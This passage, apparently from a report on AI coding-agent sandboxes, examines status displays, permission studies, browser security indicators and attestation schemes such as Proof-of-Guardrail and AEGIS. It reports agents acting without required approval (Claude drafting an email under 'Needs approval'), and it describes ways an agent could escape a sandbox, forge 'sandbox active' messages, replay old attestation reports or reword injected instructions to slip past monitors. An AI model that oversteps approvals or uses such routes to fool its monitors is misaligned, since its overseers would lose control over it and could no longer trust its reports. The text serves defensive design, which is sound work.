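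Docker Sandboxes has the most detailed live display of the four. Docker's *Usage* describes a dashboard with each sandbox's status, processor load and memory use. A second panel shows logs of outbound connections and lets the user block particular hosts. The command `sbx ls` prints a table of sandboxes with their shared folders, open ports and a status such as "running". Docker's *Sandboxes* lists five statuses for the cloud version: Running, Creating, Paused, Error and Expired. The cloud version also shows the cost and the time left.

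### A sandbox can be running but not intact

Of these displays, only Docker's connection log could contain evidence of a crossed network boundary, and the user would have to recognise it. "Running" means only that the sandbox has started and hasn't stopped, so the status can appear even when the sandbox is misconfigured or the agent has escaped.

A displayed setting can be misleading too. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes a setting called `allowedDomains` that is empty by default. An empty list permits every site that isn't on a separate blocklist. Claude Code has a setting with the same name, but an empty list there permits no site without approval. A display that read "sandbox on, allowed domains: none" could therefore mean that commands can reach almost any site in Cortex Code, or none without approval in Claude Code. Stating the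 effect would be clearer, for example "commands can contact any website".

One measure Feng and colleagues suggest is the sandbox's age, which matters because many sandboxes are kept for more than one task. In Docker's local version, reopening a project reconnects the user to its existing sandbox. Installed packages and changed settings survive restarts, and the agent has administrator rights inside the sandbox. An agent that tampers with a program during one task could therefore affect later tasks. In Docker's cloud version, users can't work out a sandbox's age from the time left, because resuming a paused sandbox resets the timer to its full length. Age is only a risk factor, since an agent can also break out within a sandbox's first minute.

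### What people understand about their agents

Some users don't know what their agents can do, so they don't know what needs confining. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a developer who realised during a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. He was alarmed and said, "it can do anything it wants".

Others may be overconfident. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. The same person can report both, because the interviewees based their understanding mostly on what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure about what happened in the background.

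One interviewee refused several requests from Codex during a debugging task. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that stops asking may have found a legitimate alternative. A sandbox record of the files and sites that the later commands used could have helped settle the question.

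The survey also suggests that people are less cautious when they believe an agent is isolated. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests there. This is reasonable if the sandbox works, but if a display wrongly shows a sandbox as healthy, users may grant the agent more access than they would have without the display.

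The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers partly through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The survey is better evidence of what experienced users want. Lasting records or audit logs appealed to 57.9% of respondents, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A complete log would be useful after an incident, but few people would read it during ordinary work.

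### When a permission setting misleads

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log marked the request as needing no approval. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt, and Michael and Roesner concluded that a model sometimes makes the decision without telling the user. The exact mechanism is uncertain because they couldn't inspect Claude's internal workings, but the label didn't match what happened.

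They found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions kept it when reopened. A display of the current policy would therefore need to include permissions the user granted weeks ago and may have forgotten.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better when they write the agent's permission policy. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access, went beyond them.

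One group approved every action individually. In the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven unnecessary actions. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unnecessary actions blocked |
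|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model approves some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Nevertheless, people in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

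The simulation had no real consequences, and a user might welcome some of the unnecessary actions. Everyone in the third group who was asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the third group, so assignment was not fully random. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the third group's difference from the first remained statistically reliable, but its difference from the second did not.

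The result still matters for evaluating a sandbox display. People can feel in control without being better protected, so a study should measure what they do when the display shows a problem, not just whether they find it reassuring or clear.

### Six signals a display could use

The table compares six possible sources of evidence. A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate task needs.

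| Signal | What it can detect | What it misses | Could the agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in force | wrong or missing limits | flaws in enforcement, harmful use of permitted access | not from inside, if the enforcing program reports it |
| Failed test of a forbidden action | a limit that isn't working | routes the test doesn't try, changes after the test | yes, if the agent runs the test or can interfere with it |
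| Contacted addresses | connections to unexpected places | theft through permitted sites, indirect connections | yes, if the log is inside the sandbox |
| Touched decoy credentials | a search for secrets, or an attempt to use them | theft of anything else | it can avoid the decoy or set off false alarms |
| Software age | missing security updates | unknown flaws, unsafe settings | not from inside, if the host reads the version |
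| Loss of contact | a crash or a disabled monitor | an escape that leaves everything running | yes, if the sandbox itself sends the signal |

The policy in force is the most useful starting point, because if it is wrong, an agent can do harm without a clever attack. But translating the policy into plain language can introduce errors. Yan also built a system in which a language model decided which tools belonged to categories such as deletion. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. This isn't a typical error rate, because Yan deliberately included difficult tools, but a display reading "never deletes anything" would have been wrong for some of them. An exact list of folders is easier to enforce, though it is harder to read.

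Claude Code's manual test, in which Claude tries to create a file in the home directory, can reveal that the sandbox isn't running. But a hostile agent could skip the attempt and report that it failed, and the home directory would contain no new file, just as if the sandbox had blocked it. A program outside the agent's control should start the test and check the result.

Users need something to compare a log of contacted addresses with, because an ordinary installation may contact several unfamiliar hosts and most users can't tell which are suspicious. The display could highlight addresses new to the project, but it would still miss data sent to an attacker's account on a familiar site.

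Decoys are more informative because they have no legitimate use. An operator can plant a file containing a fake cloud key and set an alarm for when a program opens the file or tries to log in with the key. Opening the file may be innocent, for instance if the agent is searching every file for a word. An attempt to log in is much stronger evidence of misuse, but an agent that recognises the decoy will leave it alone.

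Software age and loss of contact are easy to measure but are weak evidence on their own that a sandbox has been compromised. An old engine, like the one in arrakis, may lack important fixes even if nobody has attacked it. A lost signal may mean the computer has gone to sleep.

All six signals become less reliable if the agent takes over the host, because it could then alter the connection log, the display and the program that reads the policy. Evidence collected on another machine would survive. Attestation could also reveal some tampering, by providing a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine has loaded. A display on the user's own computer can warn of an attempted escape, but it is poor evidence after a successful one.

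### What a warning would mean

Suppose a display combines these signals into either a warning or the word "healthy". Assume that 1 in 1,000 sessions involves a breach, that the display detects 60% of breaches, and that it gives a false alarm in 1% of sessions without one. These rates are invented, but they show why a fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false warnings. In 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

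| | Warning | "Healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No breach | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

About 5.7% of the sessions with warnings (60 of 1,059) would have been breached, compared with about 1 in 2,500 of those marked "healthy" (40 of 98,941). Without any display, the user would have known only that the risk was 1 in 1,000, so seeing "healthy" would lower their estimate of the risk by about 60%.

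A developer who ran 2,000 sessions a year would get about 20 false alarms and one real warning, and would miss a breach every year or two. After the first few false alarms, many people would probably start ignoring the warnings. Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern with permission requests, where 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

Better detection alone wouldn't solve this. Even if the display caught every breach, only 9.1% of its warnings would be genuine with the false alarm rate still at 1%. For half of the warnings to be genuine with detection still at 60%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

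The display could instead warn only when two signals are both triggered. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, both would be triggered in 36% of breaches and 0.01% of other sessions. A warning would then be right about 78% of the time, but the display would miss 64% of breaches. Real signals are unlikely to be fully independent, since one unusual but harmless installation could trigger both.

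The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. If the user can easily resume work, a 5.7% chance of a breach, which is 57 times the normal risk, may justify automatically pausing the session or cutting off its network access, but it probably doesn't justify telling the user to replace every password. The display could show that advice only after stronger evidence, such as an attempt to log in with a decoy key.

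These calculations hold only if the display catches the same share of breaches whatever the agent does. An agent that knows which signals the display uses may choose a route that none of them covers, which could push the detection rate far below 60%. Developers would need to measure the detection rate against agents that try to avoid detection, and the false alarm rate in ordinary sessions with real projects. They could then replace "healthy" with a more precise statement, such as "no breach detected, network last tested two minutes ago".

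## What browser padlocks and camera lights teach about security indicators

A sandbox display is useful only if people notice and understand it, and if the agent can't control what it shows. Browsers used to show a padlock beside a site's address when the connection used HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic and verifies that the site controls the name in the address bar. Researchers have studied whether people notice and understand the padlock for over twenty years. The light beside a laptop's camera illustrates the problem of who controls an indicator.

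### A bank's page without the padlock

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up details in online accounts. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and 39 played a fictional customer. The connection to the bank was secure throughout, but the signs of danger grew more obvious over three logins. At the first, the padlock and the letters "https" were missing. At the second, the page also lacked a picture the customer had chosen, which the bank told customers to check before typing a password. At the third, a full-page warning appeared with a recommendation to close the site.

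The table shows how many people entered the password anyway, leaving out those whose behaviour the researchers couldn't verify.

| Sign of danger | Own account | Playing a role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 57 |

Not knowing about the HTTPS signs doesn't fully explain the first row, because three participants mentioned them in a later questionnaire. The warning stopped far more people, but everyone saw the signs in the same order, so some may already have been suspicious when it appeared. The sample was also narrow, since 91% were students, though none studied computing.

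People with their own money at stake were significantly more careful than those playing a role. Tests of a sandbox display should therefore use participants' real projects where possible, or they may underestimate how carefully people respond.

The chosen picture was meant to be hard to forge because a fake site wouldn't know which one to show, but an attacker who relays traffic between the customer and the bank can obtain and display it. Even the genuine picture could do harm. One participant said he had ignored the warning page because the right picture appeared after it. A secret phrase in an agent's status line would probably have the same weaknesses.

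### What people think the lock means

In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,329 Chrome users about an icon they could have just seen while browsing. Nearly all of the 733 people asked about the green lock connected it with security. Of the other 596, who were asked about the white page symbol for an unencrypted connection, only about 21% said it meant a lack of security. About 9% connected the symbol with a website's logo, and most of them thought it meant the site didn't have one. Another 1.5% thought it meant the page was secure. The respondents were 90% male and probably more interested in technology than most users, so general understanding was likely worse.

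The researchers then showed 1,000 people pairs of icons drawn from eight shapes in five colours. People associated locks and shields with safety and triangles with danger, but no combination did clearly better than the others. The shape had to convey the meaning without colour, because about 8% of men are colour-blind.

Words made more difference. In a survey of 6,462 people, 40% felt "not at all safe" when a black circle was labeled "http", compared with 58% when it was labeled "Not secure". But when a green lock was labeled "Secure", 65% expected none of the listed threats, which included malware. HTTPS protects data on its way to a site, but the site itself can still be malicious. Users might similarly take "sandboxed" to mean that everything an agent does is safe, including its changes to files it is allowed to edit.

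An indicator can also be meaningless. Felt and colleagues found that UC Browser on the iPhone showed a green shield whether or not the connection was encrypted.

Many people still misunderstood the browser padlock after it had become familiar. In a survey of 1,880 people by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), reported in *It builds trust with the customers*, 89% had misconceptions about the padlock, and only 23% to 44% mentioned it when judging whether a site was trustworthy.

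### A company name that hardly anyone missed

If a company paid to have its legal identity checked, Chrome used to show its name and country beside the address, in addition to the padlock. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether this affected what people did in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. The researchers all worked at Google, so they could use data from ordinary browsing instead of a laboratory.

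For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the company name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group included millions of installations. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been more reluctant to enter data. The two groups submitted forms at almost the same rate (43.49% of visits to the affected pages without the name, compared with 43.45% with it). They also accepted Chrome's suggestions for filling in card details about equally often. Visits, time on the page and downloads barely changed.

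One of the 20 most visited sites in the study did get significantly fewer visits. People who saw the name also opened the panel behind it more often, on 0.25% of page loads compared with 0.02%. Some of these clicks may have been accidental, since the name is a large target. Only 4.65% of users in the group with names opened the panel at all. This suggests that few people would click to see details about a sandbox, although developers may be more curious.

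The experiment used genuine sites, where nothing else looked suspicious, so it didn't test whether a missing company name would prompt someone to examine an odd address on a fake site. The researchers' surveys give little reason to expect that it would. When they showed people in the US and the UK a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country beside the company name, no more than 8% in any group mentioned it. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

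In another survey, 1,180 people saw a copy of Google's login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google. Emphasising the real domain in different ways did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in.

The company name in the address bar could also mislead people who read it. A researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments firm Stripe and obtained a valid certificate for it. In August 2019, O'Brien announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome would move the company name from the address bar to the panel that opens when users click the lock.

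### From "secure" to "not secure"

In slides for a talk on their study, Thompson and colleagues contrasted a dashboard light that reads "check engine" with one that reads "engine OK". The second light helps only if the driver notices when it goes out. The bank customers likewise had to notice that the padlock had disappeared, and none of them did.

Chrome moved towards the "check engine" approach in stages. It dropped the word "Secure" and kept only the lock, aiming to eventually leave encrypted pages unmarked. The plan was to label unencrypted pages "Not secure", but Felt and colleagues wanted to introduce the label gradually so it wouldn't frighten people away from the internet.

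The padlock had also lost much of its value as evidence. Getting a certificate was once too much trouble for a typical phishing site, which imitates a real site to steal passwords. Certificates later became free and easy to set up, as Hunt points out in *The decreasing usefulness of positive visual security indicators*. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and therefore displayed the lock, according to a Google statement quoted in Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023). Google also said that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood the lock's precise meaning. That figure probably comes from the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, since their 89% leaves 11%.

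In May 2023, the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that a "tune" icon, a common symbol for settings, would replace Chrome's lock icon. HTTPS had become so common that Google wanted people to see security as normal. TechSpot reported that Chrome would still warn people about insecure connections.

Removing the lock had a drawback, because people who did pay attention to it told von Zezschwitz and colleagues that they would hesitate to buy from a shop without it. But the case for warnings is stronger, because they don't require people to notice that something is missing. Thompson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which redesigning Chrome's certificate warnings reduced the share of people who clicked past them.

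Agent sandboxes aren't ready for the same change. Chrome could leave secure pages unmarked because nearly every page was secure, but Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If windows with and without a sandbox could both be unmarked, users couldn't tell them apart. For now, a mark on unsandboxed commands, like the red frame a Cursor user suggested, would be more useful.

A sandbox display must also show that its monitor is working, because a broken monitor gives no warnings either. Many cars briefly light the "check engine" lamp when the driver turns the key, which shows that the bulb works. A sandbox display could similarly run a harmless forbidden action at the start of each session and show that the system detected it.

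### A camera light that software could turn off

A camera light is easier to understand than a padlock because it means the camera is on. But people can rely on it only if a program that uses the camera can't turn off the light.

In *iSeeYou* (2014), Brocker and Checkoway showed that a program could record video with the camera light off on some Apple laptops and desktops made until about 2008. The light normally came on with the camera, but this depended on software inside the camera, which an ordinary program could alter without administrator rights. The researchers also used the same weakness to escape from a virtual machine to its host.

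Apple says the camera in its current Mac laptops can't activate without the light also turning on. One way to do this is to power the light from the same circuit as the image sensor, so that software can't control the light separately. A program could still take pictures while the user was looking elsewhere, but not with the light off.

A sandbox's network indicator would be similarly direct if it read the network's state straight from the firewall or proxy. It would still be weaker than a wired camera light, because firewalls and proxies are software that an attacker on the host could change.

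Even a perfect camera light doesn't show which program is using the camera or where the pictures go. During a video call the light is already on, so it can't show that a second program is also recording. A "network open" light would have the same limit while an agent was downloading packages.

### Coloured borders in Qubes OS

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that runs groups of programs in separate virtual machines and shows their windows on one screen. The user gives each virtual machine a colour, such as red for risky browsing and green for banking. A privileged part of the system draws a border in that colour around every window, and the isolated programs supply only what appears inside the border.

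A malicious program in the red virtual machine can draw a perfect copy of a banking window, including its green border. But the copy will appear inside a real red border that the program can't remove. By default, Qubes also stops programs from filling the whole screen, because they could then draw a fake desktop.

The design prevents forgery of the outer border, but it only works if people look at it. Thompson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 27 people had to recognise fake browser windows drawn inside web pages. The company name in the real address bar didn't help them, even after they had learned what it meant. A coloured border around the whole window may be harder to overlook, but the study didn't test one.

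The colour of a window's border identifies the virtual machine the window belongs to, but does not show whether that machine is intact. A program that escaped into the privileged part of the system could draw borders in any colour.

### An agent that prints its own assurance

A terminal displays whatever text it receives, so an agent or a script it runs can print "Sandbox active, no breach detected" without exploiting any flaw. Hidden instructions in a web page could cause the agent to do this, or the model could be wrong. Programs can also use control codes to change colours, move the cursor and, in many terminals, rename the window. Unless something filters those codes, a forged message can appear where the user expects the real one.

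Many people would probably believe a padlock drawn inside a web page. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst found that 23% of participants didn't look at the address bar or the browser's other security cues, and that these participants chose wrongly 40% of the time. According to Felt and colleagues, several participants thought a lock was more important inside a web page than in the browser's own frame. Honest websites may have encouraged this mistake. In *Padlock icon must die*, Hunt criticises sites that draw padlocks on their own pages, because they take advantage of people's trust in the browser's independent check.

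The right place for a sandbox display depends on what is inside the sandbox. Claude Code's agent program runs outside its built-in sandbox, so it can show a status line itself if it filters command output and clearly separates the model's text from its own messages. SideKernel puts the whole agent program inside a virtual machine, so an agent that takes over the virtual machine can control everything in the terminal window. A reliable display would then have to come from the host Mac, such as a coloured border around that window.

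An on-screen indicator isn't safe when an agent operates the user's actual desktop. The agent could open a convincing imitation of the indicator, cover the real one or dismiss a warning. The indicator could instead appear on a second device that the agent can't reach, such as a phone.

People often overlook passive signs, so a serious warning should also pause the session. A program on the host could keep it paused until the user responds outside the agent's window. The agent could still print a false assurance, but the session would stay paused.

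### Where the comparison fails

A browser helps encrypt a connection, so it can directly detect whether the connection is encrypted. A camera's circuit can likewise detect whether the sensor has power. Some facts about a sandbox are just as easy to check, including which folders it shares and whether a test connection succeeds. But an undiscovered escape produces no signal that could trigger an indicator, because when a program tricks the kernel into granting it access, the kernel may record an ordinary, permitted request.

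Escape detection more closely resembles the way browsers detect malicious sites. Felt and colleagues distinguish the security of a connection from the trustworthiness of the website. Browsers can measure connection security, but to judge trustworthiness they rely on services that identify known or suspected malware and phishing. A new phishing site may not trigger a warning until one of these services detects it. Escape detection has the same weakness because it depends on recognising traces such as an unexpected connection or the use of a decoy credential.

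In 2016, most browsers could still show a reassuring lock in the address bar after someone clicked past a malware warning, because the connection to the malicious site was encrypted. Microsoft's Edge changed the icon to reflect the malware warning, and Felt and colleagues recommended that other browsers do the same. A sandbox display needs a similar rule, so that "network policy in force" doesn't stay green after someone has tried to log in with a decoy credential.

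## Signed proof of what an agent is running in

A developer can inspect an agent's sandbox on her own laptop, but if the agent runs on another company's servers, she can't, and any display of the sandbox's state shows whatever that company's software sends. Attestation could provide better evidence, because it gives her a statement about the company's software with a signature the company can't forge.

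Attestation relies on trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a protected area of a machine that the operator's other software can't read or change.

### From a hash to a signed report

Attestation identifies a program by its hash, as SideKernel does with its system files. Nobody has a practical way to construct a different program with the same hash. The process has five steps:

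1. Reviewers approve a program and publish its hash.
2. When the operator loads a program into the enclave, the hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded. This hash is the program's measurement.
3. The user's software sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a private key that the operator can't read.
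5. The user's software checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate. It then checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the approved hash.

Different systems use different components to take the measurements. In Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's own hypervisor takes them. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the signed report contains the measurements, the time, certificates that lead back to AWS and, optionally, the nonce.

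### How an operator could reuse an old report

Suppose the approved sandbox program has the hash `7c1e` (real hashes are much longer). On Monday the operator loads it, gets a signed report without a nonce and keeps a copy. On Tuesday the operator switches to an altered version without network limits, whose hash is `b209`. When a user asks for proof, the operator sends Monday's report instead of a new one, an attack called a replay. The user's software accepts the report because the signature is genuine and the hash is the approved one.

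If the user's software sends a nonce, such as 48213, on Tuesday, the operator can't reuse Monday's report, because it doesn't contain that number and adding it would invalidate the signature. Requesting a new report doesn't help the operator either, because the hardware would sign 48213 together with `b209`.

The operator could still keep the approved program running on a second machine and forward the nonce there. The reply would be valid but would describe the wrong machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard defence, in which the signed data also include the key that the enclave uses for its encrypted connection. The user's software can then check that the report describes the machine it is connected to.

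A signed timestamp can also show that a report is old. But *RFC 9334*, an attestation framework from the internet standards body IETF, notes that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to prevent false claims about an agent's safeguards. Developers of online agents may advertise a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and answers, but users can't tell whether it is running. Sahara AI's web page for the project describes a fictional investment assistant that advertises fact-checking, although its developer has switched it off and secretly told the assistant to promote the company's shares.

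To prove that a guardrail is running, the developer loads a public software package into a Nitro enclave. The package contains a small Linux system, the guardrail and a relay that handles all traffic between the agent and its model. AWS's hypervisor measures the package. The developer then adds the private agent, whose instructions stay secret because they are not part of the measurement. Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, the open-source agent with which AISI probed its own sandbox.

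The signed report contains the package's measurement and a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the agent's answer. A user who checks both hashes knows that this answer to this message came through this package.

In the tests, the agent used GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard judged whether content was safe, but both models ran outside the enclave. The report can prove that the package contained the code for consulting Llama Guard, but the user has to trust an outside service to run Llama Guard correctly.

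The researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram signs less information than the full design does. It doesn't sign the user's message, so a signed answer of "Yes, that is safe" could belong to any question. The sample report on the project page has a timestamp but no nonce, and the page's instructions for users don't include checking the time. A developer could therefore resend an old answer with its original report, but couldn't attach an old report to a new answer because the hash of the answer would differ. Signing the user's message and a nonce would prevent both problems.

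In the paper's sample conversation, the agent adds a summary that includes the line "tee_verified: true". The model wrote that line, so it proves nothing. The relay attaches the real report separately. The signed text begins with different words from the answer in the chat. That may only be a mistake in the figure, but it shows why the user's software should compare the signed text with the answer.

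### What the proof costs

The table shows the average times with and without the enclave. Loki is a fact-checking program that searches the web.

| Task | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer, fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

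Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. Jin and colleagues attribute the slower responses to encryption and to the network relays that an enclave needs. The percentages are rough, because individual times varied widely and all the models ran on outside servers.

The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. Running it continuously would cost about $140 a month instead of $8, excluding model charges. The price is higher mainly because the whole package has to fit in memory.

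The researchers also tampered with the system, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The user's checks detected every change. This confirms that the software applies the cryptography correctly, but the researchers didn't attack the enclave itself or try to get around the guardrail.

### Why a proven guardrail can still fail

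Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. Loki missed 19% of the false claims. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail, find inputs that defeat it and still obtain valid reports.

The hypervisor doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands in the enclave may also be able to alter or bypass the guardrail without changing the package's measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions, with no code of their own. In *ClawGuard*, Jin calls the software a research prototype and says its assurance assumes that nobody can run arbitrary commands in the enclave.

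That assumption doesn't suit a coding agent, whose job is to run commands. Its commands would have to run in a separate sandbox, and the enclave would hold only the parts that enforce the limits, such as the network proxy.

### AEGIS and the agent's behaviour

An enclave with the right software can still contain an agent that follows instructions hidden in a file. Li, Niu and colleagues therefore propose checking whether an agent's actions fit its job, in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026). They designed their system, AEGIS, for supercomputers that many researchers share. An agent there usually has all the rights of the scientist who started it, including access to unrelated projects.

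Each agent gets a profile of permitted behaviour, which covers folders, network addresses, tools, data volumes and running time. The scientist can write the profile, use a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

A monitor in the machine's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program. Every second, a collector program signs these records and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. The verifier also sends random challenges so that the collector can't delay its reports. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, pause it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

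The AEGIS verifier also compares agents with each other, and raises an alarm if one writes to a file that another soon reads, unless their profiles permit the exchange. OpenAI's test agents coordinated through shared storage in a similar way, but they used a package server rather than the shared files this rule covers.

Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. Unlike hardware attestation, its evidence comes from ordinary software, and the design depends on the kernel and the collector being trustworthy. An agent that exploited a kernel flaw could make the collector sign false records. The monitor also detects only system calls that reach its own kernel, so to watch an agent in a microVM it would have to run inside the guest, where a hostile agent could attack it.

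### How AEGIS performed

Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each on one machine. The attacks used instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all 12 attempts. Detection typically took half a second because each attack started halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, it took five seconds.

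The attacks leaked some data in the half second before AEGIS detected them. The median amount ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is more than the 32 bytes in a 256-bit encryption key. In a separate simulation, the attacks sent out nearly the same amounts and achieved their aim, so the test attacks had probably finished before AEGIS detected them. AEGIS could interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but it might not detect the theft of a key in time to stop it.

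The researchers also switched off specialised checks one at a time in the simulation. Each time, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks, so detection fell to 75%. Without its list of known attack phrases, it missed the compromised tool. An attacker might evade that list by rewording the instructions. Because each of the four attacks had a matching check, the experiment shows that each check works, but not how AEGIS would handle an attack its designers hadn't anticipated.

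AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 legitimate actions in six simulated workflows. That is too few actions to show that its false alarm rate is low. Even if 7% of legitimate actions triggered an alarm, 42 actions would produce none about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues also say the result doesn't rule out false alarms.

At the one-second setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity. In worst-case tests that repeated a single operation, the kernel monitor made opening files take 24% longer and reading them 28% longer. Complete jobs should slow down much less, by at most 3.87% across the types of work that Li and colleagues simulated.

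The profile matters most, because AEGIS counts an action as a violation only if the profile forbids it. Suppose a job is allowed to read a medical file and contact the agent's model. A misled agent could send the file's contents to the model's service. AEGIS can't read encrypted traffic, so it would report a violation only if the agent exceeded its data limit. Claude Cowork's files leaked through a permitted service in the same way.

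### A new signature on an old measurement

In hardware attestation, a nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be much older. Suppose an enclave starts on 1 March with the approved program, and on 2 March an attacker exploits a flaw to change the program in memory. When a user sends a fresh nonce on 3 March, the hardware signs it together with the measurement from 1 March, and every check succeeds even though the program has changed.

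The IETF framework warns about this gap and adds that a machine's state can change right after it produces a report. Frequent reports therefore help little unless the hardware measures the program again. Starting a new enclave for every task would at least remove changes that exist only in memory.

Stored data can be out of date too. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) that an operator may be able to return an enclave to an earlier snapshot. If the user withdrew a permission after that snapshot, the agent could regain it while running exactly the approved software. Preventing this requires a separate record, such as a counter that the operator can't turn back.

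### What each could add to a sandbox display

The table compares what the two kinds of attestation could tell a user about sandbox health.

| Question | Hardware attestation | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Did the approved software load? | yes, if the report is valid | assumes that its own software is genuine |
| Does the software have flaws? | can't tell | can't tell, but may detect a forbidden action that results |
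| Is the policy sensible? | can't tell, but can identify a published policy for people to review | can't tell |
| Has the agent broken the policy since launch? | can't tell | detects recorded violations, usually within a second |
| Has data left through a permitted channel? | can't tell | only if another limit is broken |

Hardware attestation would be useful where customers can't see what a provider runs. For example, customers of E2B's cloud can't find out which version of Firecracker isolates their code. If E2B used hardware that measured Firecracker and the host's kernel, a signed report could show whether both were approved versions.

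Signed proof would have helped less in the summer's incidents. OpenAI's package server was genuine software with unknown flaws, so its measurement would have matched the approved one. In Irregular's tests, the measurement of each machine's software could have been correct even though the surrounding network was open.

Xie and colleagues say a hash identifies trustworthy code only if people have audited the source and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. They built a relay between agents and model providers and kept the part that handles users' data to 851 lines, partly to make auditing easier. When they planted ten faults in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Proof-of-Guardrail's package includes a Linux kernel and many software libraries, so reviewing all of it would take far more work.

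### Trusting the hardware maker

With a signed report, the user has to trust whoever makes the hardware and protects its keys, instead of the agent's developer. Anyone who steals a signing key, or tampers with the process that installs the keys in the factory, can forge reports. In Proof-of-Guardrail, AWS supplies the computer, measures the software and vouches for the signature, so the proof can expose a dishonest developer but can't protect the user if AWS is dishonest or compromised.

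Side channels are another weakness, because other programs on the same machine may be able to infer secrets from an enclave's timing or use of shared memory caches. Forough and colleagues cite several published attacks of this kind on SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, including Foreshadow. They conclude that trusted hardware makes it harder to read memory directly but leaves many of these channels open. For a sandbox display, the most damaging leak would be a signing key, because the attacker could then produce a valid report for any software.

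### Keeping the host out, or the agent in

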